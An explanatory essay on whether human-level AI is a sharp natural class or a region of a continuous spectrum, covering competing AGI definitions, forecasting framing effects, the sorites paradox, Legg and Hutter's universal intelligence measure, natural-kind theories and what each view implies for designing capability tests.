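# Human-level intelligence as a sharp class or a spectrum, and how to design tests of AI capability accordingly

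## What does "human-level intelligence" mean, and what would make it a class?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about which people and which tasks should count. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs well across a very wide range of tasks, and many writers, though not all, add that it must reach the human level. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. Goertzel wanted a contrast with "narrow" AI, such as a program that can only play chess. The phrase now appears in company charters and expert surveys. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent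 with its Astra model (Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*).

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed such forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labour" by 2116. Sarma and colleagues list this 69-year difference among framing effects, which are changes in an answer caused by the wording of the question. In early 2026, forecasters on the public site Metaculus put AGI at about 2033, using criteria less demanding than many definitions.

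Surveys have defined "high-level machine intelligence" in two ways. AI Impacts (2014), a research group, gives the wording used in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey, which says it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, with no requirement that they be cheaper. Differing definitions do not explain all the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who use the same definition and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

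### What the leading definitions count

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what counts as an achievement under each. Five families of definitions include something to measure.

- **Task performance.** These definitions ask whether a system does as well as people, or better, at "most" or "any" cognitive tasks, usually without saying which people or fixing the list of tasks.
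- **Levels of capability.** The "Levels of AGI" scheme from Google DeepMind has no single threshold and grades systems both on how well they perform and on how general they are: as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes it, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th.
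- **Replacing paid labour.** OpenAI, in its charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- **Cognitive abilities.** Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a system to match a well-educated adult across ten broad abilities, among them reasoning, memory and visual processing, which they adapted from a leading theory of human cognition.
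- **Speed of learning.** François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), set aside finished skill and looked at how efficiently a system picks up new skills, on tasks for which it has had no preparation.

These are different quantities, so more careful measurement won't make them agree. Aguilera Briones tested this on the common argument that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the argument could succeed under a task-performance definition. It failed under the "Levels of AGI" scheme, which placed the systems of that time at "Emerging", the level below "Competent". It also failed under the definition proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires parity across the whole range. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 under that definition, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term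 memories. The argument failed under Chollet's approach too, since the best entry in a 2025 contest solved only 24 percent of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. Newer models do better, but the verdicts differed because of the definitions and did not depend on any disagreement about what the systems could do.

Each family of definitions also leaves choices open, and AI Impacts lists several. An AI that can do everything a person does, but costs ten billion dollars a year, might matter a great deal to national security and hardly at all to the labour market. Or suppose machines replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If that doesn't count as human-level, machines could replace everyone without ever reaching human level, but if it does, someone has to decide how much worse a haircut may be. Requiring a system to be at least as good as a person at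 every skill creates another problem. By the time it masters its weakest skill, it will be far better than people at many others, so the first "human-level" system would look strongly superhuman.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared term hides disagreement about goals. To avoid this, a forecast should state the people, tasks, cost and conditions it refers to, along with the year.

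### A gap, a single ability, or a reason for the line

Suppose everyone did agree on what to count. It would still be unclear whether human-level intelligence is a natural class or a stretch of a spectrum. A natural class, or "natural kind" in philosophy, is a grouping whose members share properties because of how the world is, so that membership supports predictions. A spectrum is a range along which things differ by degree, with no gap between one group and the next. It may have one dimension or many. People who argue over which of the two describes intelligence tend to run together three questions:

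- Is there a gap between human-level minds and the rest?
- Does one underlying ability explain performance across tasks?
- Can anyone draw a line for a reason other than convenience?

A yes to one does not bring a yes to the others, as four ordinary cases show.

| Case | Is there a gap? | Is one quantity enough? | Is there a reason for the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | Yes | Yes, the number of protons | Yes |
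| Height | No | Yes | Only one from outside, such as the size of a doorway |
| Physical fitness | No | No | Only for a stated purpose, such as firefighting |
| Boiling water | None in temperature | Yes, temperature at a given pressure | Yes |

Chemical elements are the standard example of a natural class. A carbon atom has six protons and a nitrogen atom has seven, and no atom has six and a half. Someone who learns that a lump of metal is gold can predict its density, melting point and reaction with acid.

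People's heights vary along one dimension with no gap, so "tall" is a vague term. Some people are clearly tall, some clearly are not, and others are borderline cases that more precise measurement would not settle. People still draw lines on height, sometimes for good reasons. A fairground ride may turn away anyone under 1.2 metres because the safety bar will not hold a smaller child. That cutoff depends on the ride's design, so a different ride may need a different one.

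Fitness adds the problem of weighting. Suppose a weightlifter scores 90 for strength and 40 for endurance, and a runner scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, the weightlifter leads 65 to 60. If endurance counts double, the runner leads by about 63 to 57. Neither weighting is wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence has the same problem on a much larger scale. They understand it as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight all those goals and environments. For any formula that produces a precise overall score, they say, another about equally plausible formula gives a very different score.

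Debates about AI often overlook that something can change sharply as a continuous quantity increases. Temperature is continuous, but at sea-level pressure water turns to steam at 100 degrees Celsius and takes up about 1,600 times the space. A line drawn at that change is not just a convention, though it can move with conditions. On top of Mont Blanc, water boils near 85 degrees.

Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", since there is no reason to think that people are the pinnacle of intelligence. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, agrees that ability and generality are both continuous, but still draws a line at the human level. He argues that AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool, while AI that can do almost everything a person does could act as an independent agent and take over research, including research on AI. This claim is of the boiling kind,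 and it is compatible with Goertzel's remark. The human level could be an unremarkable point on the scale of possible minds and still be the point at which an economy made of human jobs starts to work differently.

Todd's argument supports drawing a line where the consequences begin, which need not be at the human level. He partly concedes this weakness, since he thinks AI might automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. AI Impacts similarly warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system strictly qualifies.

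In a talk recorded in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI. She was rejecting the assumption that progress in one domain, such as chess, is progress towards intelligence in general. One can accept her point without believing in a gap between narrow and general AI, though her wording suggests one. Lifting heavier weights does not bring an athlete closer to a good marathon time, yet athletes come in every combination of strength and endurance.

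Whether a single ability underlies performance on many tasks is a separate question. Psychologists have long debated this about people in terms of the general factor, the single statistical dimension that best summarises scores on tests that rise and fall together. A single ability would let us rank minds in one order, but the ranking could still be continuous, as it is for height.

### What the answer changes in a test

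Comparing AI with people usually requires a battery, a set of different tests given together and interpreted as a whole. An item is a question or task within a test. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a battery in which one item is to state the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride and another is to say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

Raw scores mean little until they are compared with the scores of a group of people, called the norm group. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions. The "Levels of AGI" scheme uses skilled adults instead. The choice can change the result completely. A system that reads X-rays better than 80% of adults might be worse than nearly every radiologist. *The Relativity of AGI*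 (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools that "a human" fixes no reference point. Naming a norm group does fix a reference point for a particular test, but it doesn't show that the group was the right choice.

A cut-off is a score or condition that separates human-level systems from the rest. A capability profile reports a system's scores on several abilities or occupations separately. Burnell and colleagues want a profile of ten faculties, each showing the percentage of the norm group that the system outperforms. One possible pattern they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten. This is a much harder standard than being average overall. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it (one half to the tenth power). People who do well on one faculty tend to do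 well on others, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still fall short on at least one. That makes it an odd cut-off for "human-level", though it may be a sensible one for a machine that is supposed to stand in for many different people.

The tools a tester needs depend on the answers to the three questions. If human-level intelligence is a natural class, the tester has to establish whether a system belongs to it, much as a jeweller tests whether a ring is gold. The best test items are ones that members pass and non-members fail, and the tester can concentrate them near the boundary. The tester does not need a single decisive test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports on researchers who believe that AGI is already here and who rely on a series of increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, from adequate conversation to gold-medal results in olympiads.

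If human-level intelligence is a region on a spectrum rather than a class, testers need items ranging from very easy to very hard, so that they can place any system on the spectrum and still measure improvement past the middle. If the spectrum has many dimensions, they also need a separate score for each one, because a total depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their score runs from 0 to 100 percent, with each of the ten abilities worth a tenth, but only a system at 100 percent counts as AGI. A partial score therefore measures progress under one choice of weights, but a system needs full marks on every ability to reach 100 percent, whatever the weights.

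If intelligence is more like water coming to the boil, testers have to measure both AI's capability and its effects, just as a thermometer alone would not show that water turns to steam. To check a claim such as Todd's, they would need scores along the whole range and separate observations of what AI is doing to research and employment. They could then see whether those effects change sharply, and at what score.

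## Why might no boundary exist?

Five arguments suggest that there is no right place to set a single pass mark for human-level AI. According to some, no gap separates human-level minds from the rest. According to others, no single quantity can measure intelligence. According to the most radical, general intelligence isn't real.

### Many small steps

Imagine that a developer saves thousands of versions of an AI system and gives each of them the same battery of 10,000 questions. The weakest version gets nothing right, and each later version gets exactly one more question right than the version before it. Now consider this argument:

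1. The version that gets no questions right is not human-level.
2. If a version is not human-level, a version that gets one more question right is not human-level either.
3. Therefore, the version that gets all 10,000 right is not human-level.

The argument also works in reverse. If the best version is human-level, and getting one fewer answer right never changes that, then the version that gets nothing right is human-level too. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. In the original, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC.

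Hardly anyone concludes that there are no heaps, but philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Their answers have different consequences for anyone who wants to draw a line. Suppose reasonable people would put the line for human-level AI anywhere between 5,000 and 7,000 correct answers.

| Response | Main idea | What follows for naming a line |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The word has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is | A line exists, perhaps at 5,837, but anyone who names it correctly is lucky |
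| Supervaluationist | A claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making the word precise | "There is a line somewhere" is true, but "the line is at 6,000" is not |
| Degrees of truth | Statements can be partly true | A system at 6,000 might be human-level to degree 0.5, so testers should report a degree |
| Contextualist | The boundary moves with the situation and the speaker's interests | An employer and a regulator can draw different lines and both be right |
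| Multiple-range | Even in one situation, people may stop applying the word at any of several places | A tester may choose a line within the range but can't call other people's choices mistakes |
| Nihilist | Vague words such as "heap" apply to nothing | No system is ever human-level, and nobody is bald or rich either |

Each response has a problem. Defenders of the epistemic view say that the whole pattern of a word's use fixes its boundary, but nobody can survey that pattern or explain how it does so. Those who favour degrees of truth have to explain why a borderline system is human-level to degree 0.5 and not 0.6. Supervaluationists have to accept that some version is the first human-level one, although it is not true of any particular version that it is the first. They say similarly that there is exactly one Mount Everest, although no fact settles at which millimetre of the slope it begins.

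The multiple-range view, which the philosopher Diana Raffman developed, comes closest to how examiners treat a pass mark. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone going down a list of ballerinas' ages may stop calling them "old" at 33, at 32 or at 31 and a half. Each choice is a competent use of the word, and other speakers don't have to follow it. But a speaker can't change the stopping place halfway through an argument. For AI, this means that a forecaster can legitimately pick a line before the results come in, but moving it afterwards changes the question.

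None of these theories gives a tester a way to find the line by studying AI systems more closely. Only the nihilist concludes that no system could be human-level, and that view also implies that nobody is bald or wealthy. The paradox therefore doesn't cast doubt on the clear cases. A system that gets 9,900 questions right is well past any line that anyone in the example would draw.

A believer in natural classes would also deny the second premise of the sorites, that one small step never moves something into a different class. Adding one proton to an atom's nucleus, for example, makes it a different element. The premise seems plausible for heaps because nothing special happens at any particular grain. Whether something special happens at a particular stage of AI ability is a factual question that the sorites can't settle.

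It also requires that all the versions can be ranked in a single order. The 10,000 questions gave such a ranking only because each question counted equally. A real update might correctly answer forty more questions on contract law and thirty fewer on anatomy, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much law and anatomy matter.

### Which abilities count, and how much

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any one weighting of abilities is correct. Before making that argument, they criticize "human-level" as a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people revise it whenever machines meet it. Chess once looked like a pinnacle of human intellect, but after computers mastered it, people decided that it had not required much intelligence. The standard is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. And it may be unprincipled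 because apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, so it is unclear why people should be the standard.

The complaint about shifting standards is weaker than it looks. People who stopped treating chess as proof of general intelligence had learned that a program could play superbly and do nothing else. Similarly, doctors who drop a symptom from the test for a disease because it turns out to have other causes haven't changed what they mean by the disease. On the point about apes, a line at the human level needs no deep principle behind it if its purpose is to predict when machines could do people's jobs. That purpose is a reason to compare machines with people, although it doesn't show that there is a natural boundary at the human level.

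Their deeper argument is that if no way of weighting goals and environments is uniquely correct, then no overall score is either, and no point on such a score marks where human-level intelligence begins.

Vision shows why it is hard to combine different abilities into one measure of intelligence. Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and AI researchers have worked on it for decades. A measure that leaves vision out ignores a large part of what most people's minds do, but including it requires deciding how much it counts against, say, solving verbal puzzles. A penalty for severe weaknesses could keep brilliance at one task from hiding incompetence at the rest, but someone would also have to choose the size of the penalty.

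On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, a system that goes from below human level to above it need not be level with people at any moment. Every hiker who reaches a summit by any path passes the three-quarter mark, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that intelligence has no well-defined summit and so no three-quarter mark. Colours are similar, in that two reddish patches can differ in hue, brightness and saturation in such a way that nobody can say which is redder.

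The choice of weights matters less when abilities are strongly correlated. If they all rose and fell together, almost any weighting would put systems in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a single scale loses information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". They expect weak correlations in AI because it differs from people in its architecture and training, and they point to animals, whose skills reflect the particular environments in which they evolved. Test scores can support or refute this prediction. The philosophical part of the argument shows only that no set of weights is given in advance.

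### A measure that leaves people out

Perhaps mathematics can supply the weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with nearly the same idea of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent that someone wants to measure. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons, since only its behaviour counts.
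- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. Chess is one environment, and guessing the results of coin tosses for money is another.
- Σ is a sum over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a chosen "reference machine", which works like a programming language.
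- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments dominate the total. An environment with a 4-bit description has a weight of 1/16, and one with a 14-bit description has a weight of 1/16,384. An agent that earns half the reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one scores 512 times as much as an agent that earns the full reward in the complex one and none in the simple one.

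Legg and Hutter justify this tilt by Occam's razor, the rule that the simplest explanation fitting the evidence is best. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average, and the weights give it a higher score.

The measure ranks simple agents in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to rewards scores higher. A program with a longer memory does better still, and so does one that plans ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It would weigh every possible environment by its simplicity and choose the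 best action.

Nothing in the formula marks the human score as a boundary. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments but were unsure about complex ones, because much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human senses. They wondered whether a person's score might be "not that high compared to some machine learning algorithms". In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still treat machine intelligence as a continuum that ends with this theoretical agent's kind of intelligence. They doubt that human-level AI would bring a single great change to society and think a series of changes may be more likely.

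If the measure worked, it would support a spectrum with one dimension and no natural line at the human level. But the measure depends on the reference machine. In a programming language with a one-word command for "play chess", chess has a very short description and therefore a large weight. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by no more than the length of a translator between the two. Because weight falls exponentially with program length, a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, though such a constant is harmless for many other purposes.

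Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can put AIXI near the bottom of the scale. Suppose an environment gives zero reward for ever if an agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward if it starts with any other. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for every agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts it arbitrarily close to the top. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

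Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, but said the effect should be small between simple, natural machines, at least for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define. One could call a machine natural if short programs can translate between it and a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to derive the most natural machines from how easily each can imitate the others, and found that the calculation has no solution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial criterion that a good class of machines can't permit arbitrary weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the starting point, the use of Occam's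 razor to justify the weights.

A more practical answer is to choose a reference machine openly and for a purpose. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model, so the "programs" are descriptions in ordinary words, and which ones are short depends on human culture. One item might list Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the test-taker would have to name the next country. The pattern is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item's difficulty, in bits, depends on how improbable the best such description is under the model, given the list, plus an allowance for the number of steps needed to apply it. Across twelve language models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The scale has no upper limit and no mark for the human level.

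This rules out the most extreme rigging, since no ordinary language has a short phrase for an environment that someone invented to make one agent fail badly. It does so by bringing human culture back into a measure that Legg and Hutter designed to do without it. The test also covers only one kind of problem, finding the rule behind a set of observations. It provides a usable scale with stated assumptions, but a test built on another model or another kind of problem would give a somewhat different scale.

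### Nobody is good at everything

Even people who agree on the tasks and their weights have to choose which person sets the level. A tax lawyer can't treat epilepsy, and a neurologist may not be able to draft a contract. If human-level AI has to match the best people at every task, then no human is human-level. If it only has to match some people at some tasks, then a pocket calculator is human-level. Any standard between these extremes requires choosing how many tasks to require and how well a system must do them, and the facts about people don't determine that choice.

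The strict standard also worsens the problem AI Impacts raised, that the first system to qualify would already look superhuman. Genewein and colleagues informally describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and an AI that matched the leading specialist in every field would come close to that.

People do not, however, normally require a neurologist to compose music before they credit her with general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes researchers who use this point to defend current language models. They say people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models already provide. If they are right, the argument from specialisation refutes only an overly strict definition of general intelligence, not the concept itself.

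People could also learn to do many things that they can't do now. The neurologist could probably have become a tax lawyer, and the lawyer a passable musician. If generality is the range of things someone can learn, then specialists can belong to one class even though none of them has all the skills. A tester who takes this view would set unfamiliar tasks and measure learning, as Chollet proposed, rather than count skills already acquired. This is the best reply, but it doesn't show where the boundary is, because people also differ in what they can learn and how quickly. Someone still has to decide how much learning is enough.

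### A concept like phlogiston

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the search is misguided. In an October 2025 post, reproduced in the blog essay *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she compared general intelligence to phlogiston and the aether. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released phlogiston, and nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Scientists based a good deal of research on these ideas, but neither phlogiston nor the aether turned out to exist.

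She argues that general intelligence doesn't refer to anything real, and that a richer scientific account can better explain whatever the concept once explained. She concludes that scientists should stop using the concept and help remove it from policy. In the abstract of a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, she calls "When will AGI arrive?" a bad scientific question and a harmful one for policy. She would instead ask which cluster of capabilities, human or not, people and the planet need but don't yet have. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite several other researchers who contest the scientific standing of claims about AGI.

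The comparison with phlogiston suggests a way to test whether general intelligence is real. Chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, partly because metals gain weight when they burn. If general intelligence is real, a system's results on some tasks should help predict its results on different, unfamiliar ones. If a list of separate capabilities predicts those results just as well, the concept adds nothing. Vallor's first claim is therefore partly a prediction about such results, and the analogy can't establish it.

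*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* offers a reply that holds even if she is right about the science. The essay agrees that intelligence consists of distinct capabilities, such as memory, speed and the quality of the data a learner has seen, and that no rule of thumb is good for everything. It compares AGI to a word processor. No scientific theory specifies which abilities belong together in a word processor, but people know what one is. Word processors transformed office work that had once employed large numbers of specialised typists, without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. On this view, AGI is a machine that can do enough of the tasks people now do with their intelligence that employers stop hiring people for them.

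This keeps the word usable, but the class it names then depends on how offices group tasks, which changes with technology. Such a class also supports fewer predictions than a natural class such as gold, since someone who learns that a machine has replaced most clerks can't infer that it would make a good physicist. The essay itself warns against extending the idea of general intelligence to any future machine.

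### Clear from afar, disputed on arrival

Disputes about what counts as AGI have grown as AI has improved, but that doesn't necessarily mean the concept is empty. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares talking about AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago needs to head west and doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz counts as part of the Bay Area. The passengers start to argue about that only when they get close, even though the Bay Area is a real place.

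Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, describes almost the same picture but draws a different lesson from it. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when the alternative was software that filtered spam or read zip codes, the cloud was far enough away to point at, but now AI is inside it. Serious people said that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was still a decade away. Toner recommends naming the specific milestone that matters, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

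The two positions are compatible, because Irving's comparison is about whether the concept ever meant anything and Toner's advice is about what to say now. The concept could have been useful when human-level AI was far off, even if people need more specific terms now that it is closer.

The Bay Area comparison has two limits, however. First, disputes also grow around empty concepts. Chemists argued hardest about phlogiston in the years before they abandoned it. One would expect disagreement to grow near either a real but vague destination or a mirage, so it is poor evidence for either. Second, the Bay Area is a single stretch of land, whereas a system with uneven abilities can satisfy one definition of AGI while remaining far from satisfying another.

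### Comparing without a line

The five arguments make it very hard to believe that careful study of minds would reveal a unique line. They don't rule out comparing AI systems with people or with one another. Despite their doubts about weights, Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines have much more limited abilities than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

A comparison between systems is safe when every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer. Suppose system A scores 80 in law, 70 in programming and 60 in reading diagrams, and system B scores 65, 55 and 50. A is ahead of B however the three scores are weighted. System C scores 95, 40 and 70, so it beats A if law has enough weight and loses if programming has enough. Testers can report that A is better than B and that A and C have different strengths. Supervaluationists treat vague words the same way,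 accepting what is true on every acceptable reading and leaving the rest open.

The rule fails if the list of tasks has no limits. Leike and Hutter proved that across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival. A tester therefore has to start with tasks that matter for some purpose, such as reading a hospital's scans. If a system reads every kind of scan more accurately than a particular radiologist, it is the better reader however the hospital weights the different kinds, and the hospital can know this without deciding whether the system is human-level.

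## What is the case for a real class?

Human-level AI could be a real class even if it has no natural cut-off. Hurricanes are one such class. Forecasters call an Atlantic storm a hurricane once its sustained winds reach 119 kilometres an hour, although nothing changes in the storm at exactly that speed. All hurricanes draw their energy from warm seawater, which explains why they have a warm core, often form a calm eye and weaken over land. Anyone who learns that a storm is a hurricane can predict these things without seeing it.

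### Abilities with a shared cause

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) that a real class, or natural kind, can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because something in the world keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a cat without fur or a tail is still a cat.

Ian Hacking, another philosopher, had objected that people, not nature, decide which resemblances put things in one family. Boyd replied that if people want a category to support predictions, they aren't free to choose which resemblances count. If chemists had sorted substances arbitrarily, they would have had no reason to expect the next sample to behave like past ones. Chemists do predict successfully, so the world must constrain their categories, and they have to discover which properties belong in each.

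In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner applies this account to animal thinking. Psychologists use tests to distinguish thinking from simpler processes such as reflexes, and he finds that these tests check for eight kinds of flexibility. *Cognition As a Natural Kind* (2024) lists several of them, including abstract learning, combining information from different senses, holding back a response, and forming expectations and checking them. An animal doesn't have to show all eight to count as thinking, but a shared mechanism has to explain why they usually occur together.

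One experiment shows why a single test is not enough. An animal sees a light and hears a tone together, and then gets food. Later it sees the light alone and gets food again. If it then responds less to the tone, it seems to have worked out that the light was the real cause of the food. Psychologists once treated this as a sign of causal reasoning, but others built models that produced the same result from simple associations between things that had occurred together. Researchers devised a harder version, and an association-based model reproduced that too. Buckner would ask whether the mechanism behind the animal's success also gives it the other kinds of flexibility. If so, the model may simply describe the animal's thinking at a lower level.

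For general intelligence, the cluster might include learning from few examples, planning, using language and transferring knowledge to unfamiliar tasks. Suppose that 30 out of 100 AI systems plan well and 30 transfer well. If the two abilities were unrelated, about nine systems would do both. If 27 do both, the abilities cluster, but the cause could be either a shared mechanism or developers training the same systems separately for each ability. To find out which, researchers could disable the parts that a network uses for planning. If transfer also failed while unrelated skills survived, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism.

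Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, doubts that human intelligence fits Boyd's account. Researchers who study IQ and its inheritance usually describe general intelligence as a single trait that everyone has to some degree, like height. Such a trait could be one property in a cluster, as low mood is one symptom of depression, but that doesn't make it a class. Serpico also doubts a version of the theory that treats intelligence as a cluster, and concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a kind. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares the general factor in IQ tests to horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity but doesn't explain how cars move.

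A defender of the class can borrow Pinker's comparison with cars, which vary in horsepower but all differ from carts in having an engine. On this view, some minds have a comparable mechanism that produces many abilities at once. Studies of how people differ are poorly suited to testing this claim, because everyone studied might have the mechanism.

Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomed the cluster account but resisted extending natural kinds to kinds of people, partly because people change in response to how others classify them. AI has a similar problem, since developers can train systems to meet published definitions of AGI. Two abilities might then occur together only because a definition lists both.

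### How natural is the class?

Being a natural kind may be a matter of degree. Valero Alzaga (2022), in *Naturalness, Amelioration, and Sex*, equates a kind's naturalness with its "projectibility", roughly how well observations of some members carry over to others. Gold scores very high, and "things discovered on a Tuesday" scores close to zero. Valero Alzaga contrasts natural with arbitrary rather than with artificial. Tennessine, an element that exists only because scientists made it, is as good a natural kind as gold. Being built by people therefore doesn't stop AI systems from forming a natural class.

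Other philosophers give up more of the traditional idea of natural kinds. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, holds that some classifications are more natural than others but that "there is no such thing as a natural kind". Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, proposes that natural kinds are the categories that would serve many inquirers with different aims and abilities. On that view, "human-level AI" would be a more natural category if economists, psychologists and military planners all needed it than if only investors did.

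Even if naturalness comes in degrees and almost any grouping has a little of it, we can still test whether human-level intelligence is a real class. The comparison with phlogiston suggested checking whether the label improves predictions. Suppose a forecaster has to predict an AI system's scores on fifty unfamiliar tasks. She is off by 12 points on average if she knows only that the system is "human-level", and by 7 if she knows only its average score on earlier tests. If adding the label to that score leaves her error at 7, the label has no predictive value beyond the score. If it cuts her error to 3, there is good reason to think that the label picks out something real.

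### A jump to universality

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, believes that people's minds differ in kind from those of other animals. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", beings that can come to understand anything that can be explained. The idea draws on the universal machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, which could carry out any computation that another machine of its type could by following a description of that machine step by step. Deutsch argues that brains are physical systems and that a universal computer could in principle simulate any physical system. If he is right, no alien or machine could have ideas that people could never understand, although it might have them much sooner.

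Roman numerals show why Deutsch thinks universality arrives in a jump. The largest number that the seven standard symbols can express in the usual way is 3,999. A new symbol for 5,000 raises the limit to 8,999, and going further requires another symbol. Modern notation can express any whole number using the digits 0 to 9 and the rule that each place is worth ten times the place to its right. Universality is all-or-nothing in the sense that a notation that stops at a billion is no closer to it than one that stops at a hundred, because both leave out infinitely many numbers.

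But real minds have limited memory and time. A laptop can do a billion simple steps in about a second, while a person doing one step a second without rest would need almost 32 years. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that a universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than the original does. If intelligence includes responding promptly, the universal machine could be much less intelligent than the original.

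Errors also limit what a mind can do. If each step in an argument has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, a 100-step argument comes out right only 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step argument almost never does.

Deutsch's answer is that people can extend their memory with paper, work faster with computers, and find and correct their mistakes. The last point has some mathematical support. John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a machine made of unreliable parts can compute reliably if each part fails rarely enough and the failures are independent. Error rates vary smoothly, but a small improvement that takes them below the threshold can remove the limit on how long a reliable computation can be. Minds may not meet the independence condition, because someone who misunderstands a concept may check their work with the same misunderstanding.

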